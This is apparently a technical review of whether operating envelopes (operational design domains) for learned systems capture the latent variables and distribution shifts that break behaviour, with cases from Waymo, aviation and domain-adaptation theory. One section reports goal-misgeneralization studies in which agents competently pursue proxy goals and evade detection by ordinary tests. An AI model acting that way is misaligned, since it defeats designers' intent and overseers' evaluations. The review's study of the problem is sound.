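# Whether observable operating conditions can capture the shifts that break learned behaviour

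## What operating conditions are, and how learned behaviour can break

An operating envelope is the set of conditions, defined by explicit variables, under which a developer or regulator permits a system to operate. Engineers have long set such limits for machines, and they now also set them for systems that learn their behaviour from examples or rewards instead of following hand-written rules. A driverless car may be approved for certain roads, speeds and weather, and a program that reads medical scans for certain scanners and groups of patients. Driving and aviation standards call the envelope an operational design domain, or ODD, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes using ODDs for more general AI systems. Such limits protect people only to the extent that the listed variables capture whatever makes the system fail.

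The robotaxi company Waymo operates under an envelope of this kind in California. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) is about two pages long and covers every type of road a ride-hailing service could use, every speed limit, every hour, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the roadway, and a map marks the permitted area. California narrowed these terms in November 2026 by ordering Waymo off freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo's operational design domain statement doesn't mention electrical power or traffic signals.

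On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and in some cases to ask a remote operator for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the confirmation step had worked well in smaller outages. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive faster than the operators could answer them. Some cars waited at intersections, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m. the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though Waymo says dark signals did not cause all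 of them. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles, compared with six the previous Saturday, and one immobile car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Every condition in the statement still held while this happened, so this was an in-envelope failure, though not clearly a failure of machine learning. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. The cars could handle a dark traffic signal. The failure occurred when a large part of the fleet requested help at once, which no variable in the envelope tracked.

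### What the list leaves out

An envelope variable is a recorded variable that helps to state the envelope, such as speed, rainfall or scanner model. The inputs are whatever the system itself receives, such as camera images, radar returns, the pixels of a scan or the words of a request. A latent variable is a factor that affects whether the system behaves well but is not among the envelope variables. It may still appear in the inputs. For example, a dark traffic signal and the length of the queue for a remote operator are both latent with respect to Waymo's statement, but only the signal appears in the camera images.

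Envelope variables usually describe a situation in far less detail than the inputs do. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe an ODD as a set of parameters with permitted ranges and the relations among them, such as how a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. They describe a scene as one set of values for those parameters plus the data from all the sensors. A single camera image holds millions of numbers, while the envelope's entry for the same instant might read "city street, 25 miles per hour, light rain, night". That entry fits both an empty road and one where a child is stepping out from behind a van. Some coarseness is unavoidable because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes, nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation.

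In practice, however, operating conditions range from high-level operating parameters to data ranges for the model's own inputs, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) gives an example at the input level. The program reads 14 flight parameters at 25 successive moments, or 350 numbers, and the engineers define its envelope using the same 14 parameters. A component on board can then compare each input with the envelope directly, but a factor that none of the 14 parameters reflects would remain latent.

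A situation can fall inside a system's operational design domain (ODD) but outside what the system has learned. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images is inside it, yet the detector may not have learned that sign. Flaws in the training process can also keep the detector from learning some signs that the data did cover. For this reason, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) asks developers to assure both that inputs belong to the ODD and that they match the distribution the developers considered when they built the model.

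### How the mix of situations changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in training or testing and the mix in deployment. For example, a program that forecasts a bakery's sales might be trained on ordinary weeks and then used at Christmas. Researchers describe such shifts with two quantities. If x is the input and y is the correct output, P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each output is to be correct for a given input.

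In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and right answers, P(y | x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that engineers train on daytime images and then use at night. Dark images become more common, but what counts as a pedestrian does not change. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, explains that the model can still do worse because that relation may hold only for some features of the input, and a model that learns from limited data also picks up spurious features, which predict the right answer in training but not in all the situations the system will meet. Piratla retells an old anecdote about a program that learned to tell photographs of tanks from photographs of empty forest by their brightness, because the photographers had taken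 the tank pictures on a cloudy day. A model can also do worse on kinds of input that its training data barely covered. Piratla cites speech recognisers that got 4% of words wrong for American English and between 11% and 55% for Indian accents.

In a conditional shift, the relation between the recorded variables and the correct output changes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that predicts from a household's attributes whether it receives food stamps, the American public benefit for buying groceries. Eligibility rules differ between states, so two households with identical attributes can have different correct answers if they live in different states. Many writers, including Hodge and colleagues, call this concept shift. The terminology is not settled, and *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, uses "conditional shift" to mean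 a change in the inputs within each class.

Which of the two shifts has occurred depends partly on what people chose to record. If the household's record includes the state, the relation becomes stable again, and a move from one state to another is a covariate shift. Recording the state does not by itself fix a model trained on data from only one state. When deployment inputs are absent from the training data, there is no earlier relation to compare with the new one, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in P(y | x) is then ill-defined.

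Reddy and colleagues generalise the point to an unrecorded factor U that influences both the inputs and the correct outputs. When U becomes more or less common, P(x), P(y) and P(y | x) can all change, even though the relation between x and y at each fixed value of U stays the same. In their simulation, the output rose with the input inside every environment, but a model trained only on the pooled data learned that the output fell as the input rose. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that shifts in P(y | x) are common in tables, because tables omit variables, whereas image data mostly show shifts in the inputs, because people label pictures consistently.

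An operating envelope is in effect a very small table that leaves out most of what a camera records. A change that is only a covariate shift for the camera can therefore be a conditional shift for the envelope. For example, when traffic signals go dark, the correct response to a full image of a dark signal stays the same, but the correct action at the next intersection given only "city street, night" changes.

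### Lost competence and wrong goals

Suppose a household robot learned to vacuum by being rewarded for the dirt it collected. All its training homes had hard floors, and the crumbs were always under the dining table. On a deep rug, its wheels spin and it stops. This is capability misgeneralization, in which the system no longer acts competently in a new situation. In another home, the family eats on the sofa, so the crumbs fall there. The robot crosses the room without trouble but vacuums under the table, where the floor is already clean. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. "Clean under the table" is a proxy goal, meaning an unintended goal that called for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one during training.

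Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed the partner and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. The reward had been correct throughout training, so a badly written objective did not cause the failure. On this definition, a system's goal has misgeneralized if its behaviour fits the pursuit of some other task while it remains capable of the intended one, whether or not the system wants anything.

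Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had already formalised this distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and demonstrated it, most famously with a game-playing agent that ran past the coin it was supposed to collect. They argue that competent failure may be more dangerous, since an agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Shah and colleagues' results support this argument. Their agent that followed the wrong partner scored far worse than one that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored about zero.

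Ordinary testing can miss a proxy goal completely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides game levels by whether they distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and an agent with the wrong goal can score well on every level that does not. In the sphere experiment, the partner's reliability determined whether the two goals could be told apart. An engineer writing an envelope for that agent might well have listed the map's size, the number of obstacles and the presence of a partner, but not whether the partner knew the way.

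### The question stated exactly

Let e stand for one permitted setting of the envelope variables, such as a city street at night in light rain, and let u stand for a value of the latent variable. Then

failure rate at e = Σ P(u | e) × failure rate at (e, u), summed over all values of u.

A failure here may be either a loss of competence or the pursuit of a wrong goal. Testers measure the left-hand side. If rainy nights become more common, they can give the failure rate for rainy nights more weight and recalculate the overall risk. They cannot adjust for a change in u this way, because nobody recorded it.

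A tested envelope therefore stays valid in three cases. In the first, failure does not depend on the hidden factor u, so u can vary without effect. In the second, P(u | e) is the same as it was in testing, so the measured failure rate still applies even if some values of u are disastrous. In the third, the failure rate is acceptable for every value of u that can occur, so no change in their proportions can push the overall rate over the limit. If none of these holds, the test result can be right only by chance.

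A system might fail in 1% of cases without some hidden condition and in 60% of cases with it. If the condition is present in 1% of test cases, the failure rate in testing is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 1%, or 1.59%. If it is present in 30% of cases in deployment, the failure rate there is 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 1%, or 18.7%. The failure rate has increased almost twelvefold, even though none of the variables that define the operating envelope have changed.

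The test would have given little warning. About ten of 1,000 test cases would have had the hidden condition. They would have accounted for about six of roughly sixteen failures, and nothing in the record would have distinguished those six from the others. A shift much smaller than the jump to 30% could also cause trouble. If the regulator's limit were 2%, the system would pass its test and then breach the limit as soon as the condition's share rose from 1% to about 1.7%.

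Researchers and engineers have given four answers to whether a list of recorded variables can secure one of the three cases, and whether anyone can establish that it does before the system fails. The engineering view is that no test result or permit means anything without stated limits, and that testing and monitoring within those limits can keep the remaining risk tolerable. The theoretical view is that limits on recorded variables or inputs cannot by themselves guarantee behaviour, because the relation between what people record and what the system ought to do can change while every limit holds. The argument from learned goals is that failure may depend on which goal the system acquired in training, and that the situations that expose a wrong goal may differ from the tested ones in a way nobody thought to list. The intermediate view is that a recorded variable can be a proxy that carries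 imperfect information about a latent variable, and that under specific assumptions this information is enough to make the limits useful.

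## The case for stating permitted conditions explicitly

A failure rate is a proportion of some set of situations, so it has no definite meaning until someone specifies the set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* illustrates this with a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs and gets 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs right. A tester who collects 900 cats and 100 dogs will correctly measure an accuracy of 94%, while another who collects 100 cats and 900 dogs will, just as correctly, measure 86%. If the customer wants to use the program in Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the expected accuracy is 90.7%, but the testers could have found that figure only if somebody had told them where the program would be used.

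Hazard analysis also requires stated operating conditions. Engineers list what could go wrong with a machine and estimate how likely and how severe each mishap would be. The chance that a driverless train hits someone depends partly on how many people stray onto the track per hour of operation. Analysts can estimate that for a particular set of lines, but not for railways in general. Without a stated setting, they also have no clear way to limit which hazards belong on the list.

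Engineers also need stated limits to program how a system responds when it crosses them. For example, a car's cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at an oblique angle. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers should then include the lighting conditions in the car's operational design domain. The car can compare its sensor readings with the limit and, if it has crossed the limit, slow down, pull over or hand control back.

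The strongest engineering argument for stating an operating envelope is that a system released without one still fails under some conditions, but its users cannot find out which conditions the developer tested. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023), the international standard for describing operational design domains (ODDs), grew out of this concern. In a 2022 draft, ISO used "informed safety" to mean that users understand what an automated driving system can and cannot do, and called defining the ODD the first step in establishing the system's capability. On this view, an incomplete list is better than an unwritten one because other people can read it, test against it and point out what is missing.

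### How engineers write the list

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, a standard on driving automation by the engineering association SAE International. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". Its examples include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road, but developers choose which variables to use.

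Two later standards, the British Standards Institution's PAS 1883 (2020) and ISO 34503 (2023), supply a common vocabulary. The draft of ISO 34503 divided operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers zones, junctions, temporary structures and the drivable area, including its lanes, signs, edges and surface. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, lighting and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Under each heading, a developer states which conditions the envelope includes, which it excludes and which it permits only if some further condition is met. The standard does not cover how to test the conditions or how to monitor them on the road.

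An envelope must specify how parameters relate as well as their ranges, because some combinations of permitted values may be dangerous or impossible. Christensen and colleagues follow common usage in calling the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations among them its ontology. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe a learned component that may operate during take-off at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet, and at speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound). The ranges alone would allow an aircraft to stand still at 15,000 feet, although no runway is that high. A relation between altitude and speed excludes that combination.

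Experts can often set the ranges from experience, but the relations are harder to define. According to Christensen and colleagues, some are almost impossible to define in advance, for example when they depend on a process as complex as the weather.

### Envelopes for learned components in aircraft

In aviation, developers also use a learned component's envelope to decide which data to collect for training and testing, and which inputs to watch for in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, calls this envelope the operational design domain (ODD) and distinguishes it from the operational domain of the whole system. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA expects developers to derive the ODD from the system's operational domain and add parameters that matter only to the learned component, such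 as the brightness and contrast of a camera image or the blur from vibration. Developers may also make the ODD narrower than the system's domain if the model performs well enough only in part of it.

A missing parameter can therefore cause problems both when developers choose the data and when they decide what to monitor. EASA calls a "correct and complete" definition of the ODD a prerequisite for data of adequate quality. To show that a definition meets this standard, it suggests a review by experts in the component and the surrounding system. Such a review can catch omissions that a specialist would recognise, but it doesn't measure how many remain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure for the definition because, it says, developers receive no further guidance on the concepts involved. EASA (2026) has since released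 a third issue of its guidance for comment, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human user present.

Kaakai and colleagues, who work for aerospace companies and a NASA contractor, wrote their paper as groundwork for an industry standard. They sort an envelope's parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind or dust. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's state, such as altitude and pitch. System health parameters cover the worn or broken parts that the component has to tolerate.

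They also classify the data that a component may encounter in service, including data that expose a mistake in the envelope. In the example above, a heavy cargo aircraft may exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, which puts its data outside the envelope even though the component should handle them. This mistake is fairly easy to find because a monitor will flag the speed, and engineers can then raise the limit.

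The opposite mistake is more serious. The envelope in the example has two parameters, altitude and Mach number, and leaves out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. If the training flights took place in cooler air, the component may respond on a warm day as if the aircraft were flying more slowly, even though both Mach numbers are well inside the permitted range. Kaakai and colleagues use "Novelty" for data that satisfy every stated parameter but that a better list would have excluded. They warn that monitoring may not detect such data, because engineers who knew how to detect them would have made the relevant feature a parameter.

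In this report's terms, air temperature in that example is a latent variable, and the wrong response is an in-envelope failure. The engineering literature has a name for this problem, and its main remedy is to search more thoroughly for parameters during development. As a backup, Kaakai and colleagues suggest checking the component's outputs, since a response outside the plausible range can reveal that something is wrong even when every input looks normal.

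### Deriving the envelope from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues try to rely less on expert foresight by calculating the envelope from operating records. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the values of the chosen parameters, such as altitude, climb rate and time to the closest approach of another aircraft. The engineers label each record as inside or outside the intended conditions, set aside a random sample of the inside records for later calibration, and merge records that differ by less than the recording equipment can resolve. The method then builds the envelope around the remaining inside records, which serve as anchor points.

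Next, the method measures how close any new situation x is to each anchor. It uses a bell-shaped function, or kernel, that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × Σ (xₖ − aᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ), summed over all parameters k.

Here aᵢₖ is the value of parameter k at anchor i, and vᵢₖ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the affinity falls off in that direction. The method calculates these widths from the distances between neighbouring anchors. An anchor with close neighbours gets a wide kernel, so the region is connected where data are plentiful. An isolated anchor gets a narrow kernel, which covers little beyond the anchor itself.

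The separate affinities then have to become a single score. The method combines them with a formula called a noisy-OR:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)).

The formula treats each anchor as an independent chance to include the situation, which is excluded only if every anchor fails to include it. If two anchors each give an affinity of 0.6, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. A third such anchor raises it to 0.936. The score never exceeds 1 and doesn't depend on the order of the records.

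The engineers may also have records of conditions that the envelope must exclude. The method finds the excluded record with the highest score, identifies the anchor that contributes most to that score, and narrows that anchor's kernel by a fixed factor. It repeats this until every excluded record scores below a ceiling the engineers chose.

The last step is to set the membership threshold. The engineers choose what share of permitted situations they are willing to reject by mistake, say 10%, and the method scores the inside records it set aside at the start. With 999 such records, the threshold is the 100th lowest score, and a new record from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling below it. This guarantee limits how often the envelope wrongly excludes permitted situations, but not how many dangerous ones it lets in.

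### How well the derived envelopes matched

Christensen and colleagues first tested the kernel method on artificial regions whose true boundaries they knew, comparing it with several other methods. One was the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. They scored each match by dividing the area that the derived and true regions share by the area that the two cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. For a region made of two separate discs, the kernel method scored 0.855 and the hull 0.488, because the hull also filled the gap between the discs. For a banana-shaped region, the scores were 0.775 and 0.338. On a ring, the two methods scored almost the same. Several standard statistical methods ranked points slightly better than the kernel method on these shapes. Christensen and colleagues do not claim superior accuracy, but they argue that certification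 needs a method that gives the same envelope every time from the same records.

More parameters made the task harder. In a test with five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. With a threshold calibrated on held-out records, it rejected between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points across three test regions, including the five-parameter one.

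The aviation test used simplified research versions of an aircraft collision avoidance system. One version advises a pilot to climb or descend, the other to turn. The researchers built envelopes from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states and checked each against a million sample situations. More than 99% of the situations the method placed inside the envelope were permitted. But when the threshold was calibrated to wrongly exclude 10% of permitted situations, the method recognised only 59% of them for the climbing system and 46% for the turning system. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted region, and the 10% guarantee applies only when situations are distributed as they were in the records.

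In a separate experiment, the researchers marked a dangerous region as forbidden. In this region, another aircraft was within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from its closest approach. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of held-out points from the region. The kernel method accepted 4.2% when it had no anchors there, and 0.55% after the correction for known outside points.

These results show that records can recover the shape of an envelope, including relations that experts would struggle to write down, but not that records can reveal which parameters the envelope needs. The method starts from a fixed set of coordinates, and the true region used those same coordinates in every test, so a missing coordinate could not have affected any result. The test points came from the same processes as the anchors, and the paper did not examine how the method performs under distribution shift.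 The paper states that the envelope reflects where data are dense, not where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that occurs often in the records will therefore fall inside the envelope unless someone has labelled it as outside.

In the aviation test, the data for the climbing system always showed the other aircraft flying level. A parameter that never changes adds no information about distance, so the researchers removed the other aircraft's vertical speed from the calculation. This did no harm in their test, because the reference envelope permitted only level flight. In ordinary records, though, a condition may have stayed constant only because no other condition had come up yet. An envelope without the other aircraft's vertical speed would give the same score whether that aircraft was level or climbing steeply. Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert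 judgement, and an expert who noticed the missing variable could restore it.

### Adding how often conditions occur

An envelope usually separates permitted conditions from forbidden ones without indicating how common each is. Two testers can therefore stay inside the same envelope and still report different accuracies, as in the cats and dogs example. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, by Hans-Werner Wiesbrock of the German company ITPower Solutions, addresses this by adding a probability to each class of situations. For a driverless train, a class might combine a regional line, a sharp curve, a signal at medium distance and heavy rain.

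Nobody could write down a probability for every such combination. In Wiesbrock's method, the engineer states how common each value is by itself, such as the share of days with strong wind, and then describes the main dependencies, such as the tendency of high-speed lines to have gentle curves. An algorithm fills in the rest to produce a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each variable depends on others. Testers can draw cases from the network in realistic proportions or use it to reweight existing results.

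The probabilities also help testers decide when they have tested enough. If p is the failure rate and testers want to know it to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, they need about

n = (1.96 / d)² × p

randomly drawn cases. A failure rate near 1% takes about 9,600 cases to measure to within 0.2 percentage points. A rate near one in a million takes about 15 million cases to measure to within half of its own size. For this reason Wiesbrock expects testers to generate many of their cases in simulation, which adds the question of whether the simulator contains the conditions that matter.

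Wiesbrock argues that engineers should keep dividing situations into classes until the system is about equally likely to fail in every situation within a class. If they reached that point, a change in latent variables could no longer invalidate the test result. But Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically, and recommends making the model as fine as resources allow, arguing that any approximation of the real mix is better than none.

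The same work gives an example of what a coarse division can hide. Suppose a train's detector may miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. It misses people with light skin in one case in 10 billion and people with dark skin in two cases in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly one in 100 million, so the system almost meets its target even though it misses people in one group 200 times as often as in the other. Once the model includes skin colour, testers can apply the limit to each group separately, and the system fails. This is a real advantage of explicit conditions, because people can debate a named variable, but somebody has to think of including skin colour first.

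### When the list is incomplete

Advocates of explicit limits accept that their lists have gaps. In 2019, Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik published one of the most detailed lists for driverless cars in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, covering operating conditions, objects and events, vehicle manoeuvres and fault handling. They write that any such list "is unlikely to be complete" and offer theirs as a starting point for a public master list. Its purpose is to keep developers from overlooking issues that somebody already knows about. The list includes temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation, and they ask developers to record which elements are rare but still within scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. They end an online excerpt, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), by asking readers what they missed. One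 reader replied that the list should cover malicious exploitation.

The car industry also formally accounts for unknown dangers. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, covers harm from systems that have not malfunctioned but whose design is inadequate for the situation. It sorts scenarios into four categories by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, so one category contains hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet identified. The developer tries to shrink this category through analysis, testing and experience on the road until the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not have to show that the category is empty.

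Engineers therefore answer the objection by treating the list as a working document. Developers test, find failures, add a parameter or narrow a range, and test again. Kaakai and colleagues describe this cycle and include in it the analysis of data from aircraft in service. In the meantime, a safe fallback is supposed to limit the harm. ISO 34503 uses the term minimal risk manoeuvre for the action an automated car takes to reach a safe state, and in an aircraft a conventional component can take over from a learned one. If a system could always recognise that something had gone wrong and respond safely, gaps in the list would do little more than interrupt service.

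Each half of this reply has a weakness. A fallback needs a trigger, and Kaakai and colleagues' "Novelty" data may not provide one, because every stated condition still holds. Whether monitors that examine the raw inputs can do better is a separate question. The fallback must also be safe in the circumstances that trigger it. Waymo's cars waited for confirmation at dark traffic signals, which was cautious for a single car but worked poorly when hundreds did it at once.

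Revision requires a failure to learn from. The correction step of Christensen and colleagues removes only conditions that already appear among the outside records, and they warn that it may leave other unsafe regions in place. The step also assumes that no record is both inside and outside, but a latent variable can produce that conflict. Two flights may have identical recorded values and differ only in something that nobody measured, and one may go well while the other goes badly. The engineers can then forbid those values, which also rules out the flights that went well, or add the missing parameter. If they add it, their old records have no value for it, and they may have to collect much of their evidence again.

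The reply therefore holds only if the first failures are tolerable. Suppose that a hazardous condition missing from the list occurs on one trip in 10,000. A test of 1,000 trips has about a 90% chance of never meeting it. A fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day will meet it about five times on the first day, and about 150 times if the engineers need a month to find the cause and revise the envelope. This is an acceptable way to learn if each encounter leaves a car stopped in an awkward place, but not if each one kills somebody. The calculation also depends on people noticing the failures and tracing them to the missing variable. People notice a stopped car within minutes, but a tumour that a program overlooks on a scan may not come to light for years.

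Besides revision, aviation regulators use assurance levels, which they assign to each item of software or hardware according to how severe its failure could be. Level A is for failures that could be catastrophic, and level B is for those one step below. In its 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept machine learning only in components with no level A or B items, and would reconsider once it had more experience with the technology. It set a lower limit, level D, for systems that learn from unlabelled data, for which methods of showing compliance are less mature.

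## The theoretical case that conditions on inputs cannot guarantee behaviour

Engineers who add a variable after each failure rely on tests and service records to reveal the variables that matter. Learning theorists have worked out how much such records can reveal even in principle. They study domain adaptation, in which people train a model in one setting, called the source, and use it in another, called the target. For example, a spam filter may learn from existing users' email and then serve a new user. Its developers have many source emails, each with a label giving the correct answer ("spam" or "not spam"). They also have the new user's emails, but without labels, because she hasn't marked any yet.

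An engineer with an operating envelope is in a similar position, because test records come with correct answers, but in deployment the engineer usually sees only the inputs and the envelope variables. The main theorems about domain adaptation are therefore relevant to envelopes too, although they need some translation.

### A bound with one term that nobody can measure

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input a label, here 0 or 1, and its error is the share of inputs it gets wrong. The learner chooses from a fixed class of classifiers, such as all neural networks with a certain layout. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier h in the class satisfies

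target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + λ.

Developers can estimate the source error by counting mistakes on labelled source examples.

The divergence measures how much the source and target input distributions differ in ways that this class of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. If two spam filters in the class disagree on 5% of the existing users' emails and 12% of the new user's, half the divergence is at least 0.07.

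Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs. In practice, they approximate it by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better that classifier does, the larger the divergence. The full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error. For classifiers as simple as a single cut-off on a line, 100,000 unlabelled inputs from the source and another 100,000 from the target reduce the allowance to about 0.07 at 95% confidence.

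The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class achieves on the source and the target. If the best compromise filter mislabels 1% of the old emails and 3% of the new user's, λ is 0.04. A large λ means no classifier in the class does well in both settings, so training on the source can't be expected to produce one that works on the target. To calculate λ, developers would need the target labels, which they don't have. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, call terms of this kind "nonestimable", and most of the bounds in their survey contain one.

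The proof compares h with h*, the best compromise classifier. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors on the source and target.

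### An example in which the measurable terms look harmless

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which λ is large even though the source and target inputs are distributed almost identically. The example has 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, alternating between target and source and starting with a target point. The correct label is 0 for the 1,000 source points and 1 for the 1,000 target points. The learner may use only threshold classifiers, which assign 1 to every point left of a cut-off and 0 to the rest.

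The learner sees labelled source points and unlabelled target points. To label every source point correctly, it must put the cut-off at or to the left of the first source point. At most one target point lies to the left of that source point, so the classifier mislabels at least 999 of the 1,000 target points.

The measurable quantities do not reveal this. Two threshold classifiers disagree only on the points between their cut-offs. The numbers of source and target points in any such stretch differ by at most one, so the disagreement rates differ by at most 0.001 and the divergence is 0.002. The same labelling rule, "odd positions are 1 and even positions are 0", holds for all 2,000 points, so this is a pure covariate shift.

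Only λ reflects the problem. Moving the threshold right past one source point and one target point corrects one label and makes another wrong, so no threshold has a combined error below 0.999. For a classifier with no source error, the bound on target error is 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1. This bound is correct, but a classifier that is wrong about every target point would still satisfy it.

The source and target have no points in common, whereas real deployments repeat many situations from testing. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that giving every missing point a tiny probability removes this difference without changing the outcome.

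The example becomes more relevant to envelopes if the records are coarser than the inputs. Suppose an instrument groups the positions into neighbouring pairs, each with one source point and one target point, and records only the pair. The source and target records then have the same distribution, but the correct answer for every record is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. A covariate shift in the inputs has become a complete conditional shift in the records. The same can happen when a camera image is recorded only as "city street, night".

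### Which assumptions are enough

The trouble in this example can arise with any learning algorithm. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues considered three assumptions that people use to justify applying a model in a new setting: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. They proved that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two is not enough. In either case, for any algorithm and any amount of source labels and unlabelled target inputs, there is a correct labelling for which the algorithm has at least an even chance of getting at least half the target cases wrong. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, and the covariate-shift assumption then adds nothing.

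The proof that covariate shift and a small divergence do not guarantee a low target error uses the alternating points again. There are two possible worlds, one in which every target point is labelled 1 and one in which every target point is labelled 0. Within each world, the source and target share the same labelling rule. The learner receives identical data in the two worlds, so it produces the same classifier, which gets a target point wrong in one world whenever it gets that point right in the other. Its target errors in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

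The other proof concerns reweighting, in which testers give more weight to situations that have become more common, such as rainy nights. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 again above that. If the model must predict 1 below a single cut-off and 0 above it, the best cut-off is 0.7, which gets 10% of the source wrong. In deployment, every input lies between 0.9 and 1. The developers reweight the source data to count only the cases in that range. Those cases are all labelled 1, so the developers move the cut-off to 1.

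This reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are also 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. The developers have the same source labels and unlabelled target inputs in both cases, so they can't tell which will happen. The full proof alternates source and target points in the top range, so that the labelling rule formally remains unchanged either way.

A reweighted test result can be equally misleading. The tester would report that the cut-off at 1 makes no errors between 0.9 and 1, even in the world where it is wrong every time.

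### From inputs to operating envelopes

These theorems are about choosing a classifier, but the argument also applies to an envelope, which is a rule for deciding when a system may operate. Whoever applies the rule also has only the recorded data. If the rule uses conditions computed from the inputs, such as the brightness of an image, those conditions are identical in the two worlds above because the inputs are identical. The rule therefore gives the same decision in both worlds, so it either permits operation in a world where the system fails or forbids it in a world where the system might have worked well.

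A variable recorded separately, such as the road temperature from a roadside station, adds information. But engineers can append it to the input, and the theorem then applies to the longer input. Two worlds can still match in everything recorded and differ in the correct answers. The same is true for any finite list of further variables, unless the list determines the correct answer and the tests have covered its values.

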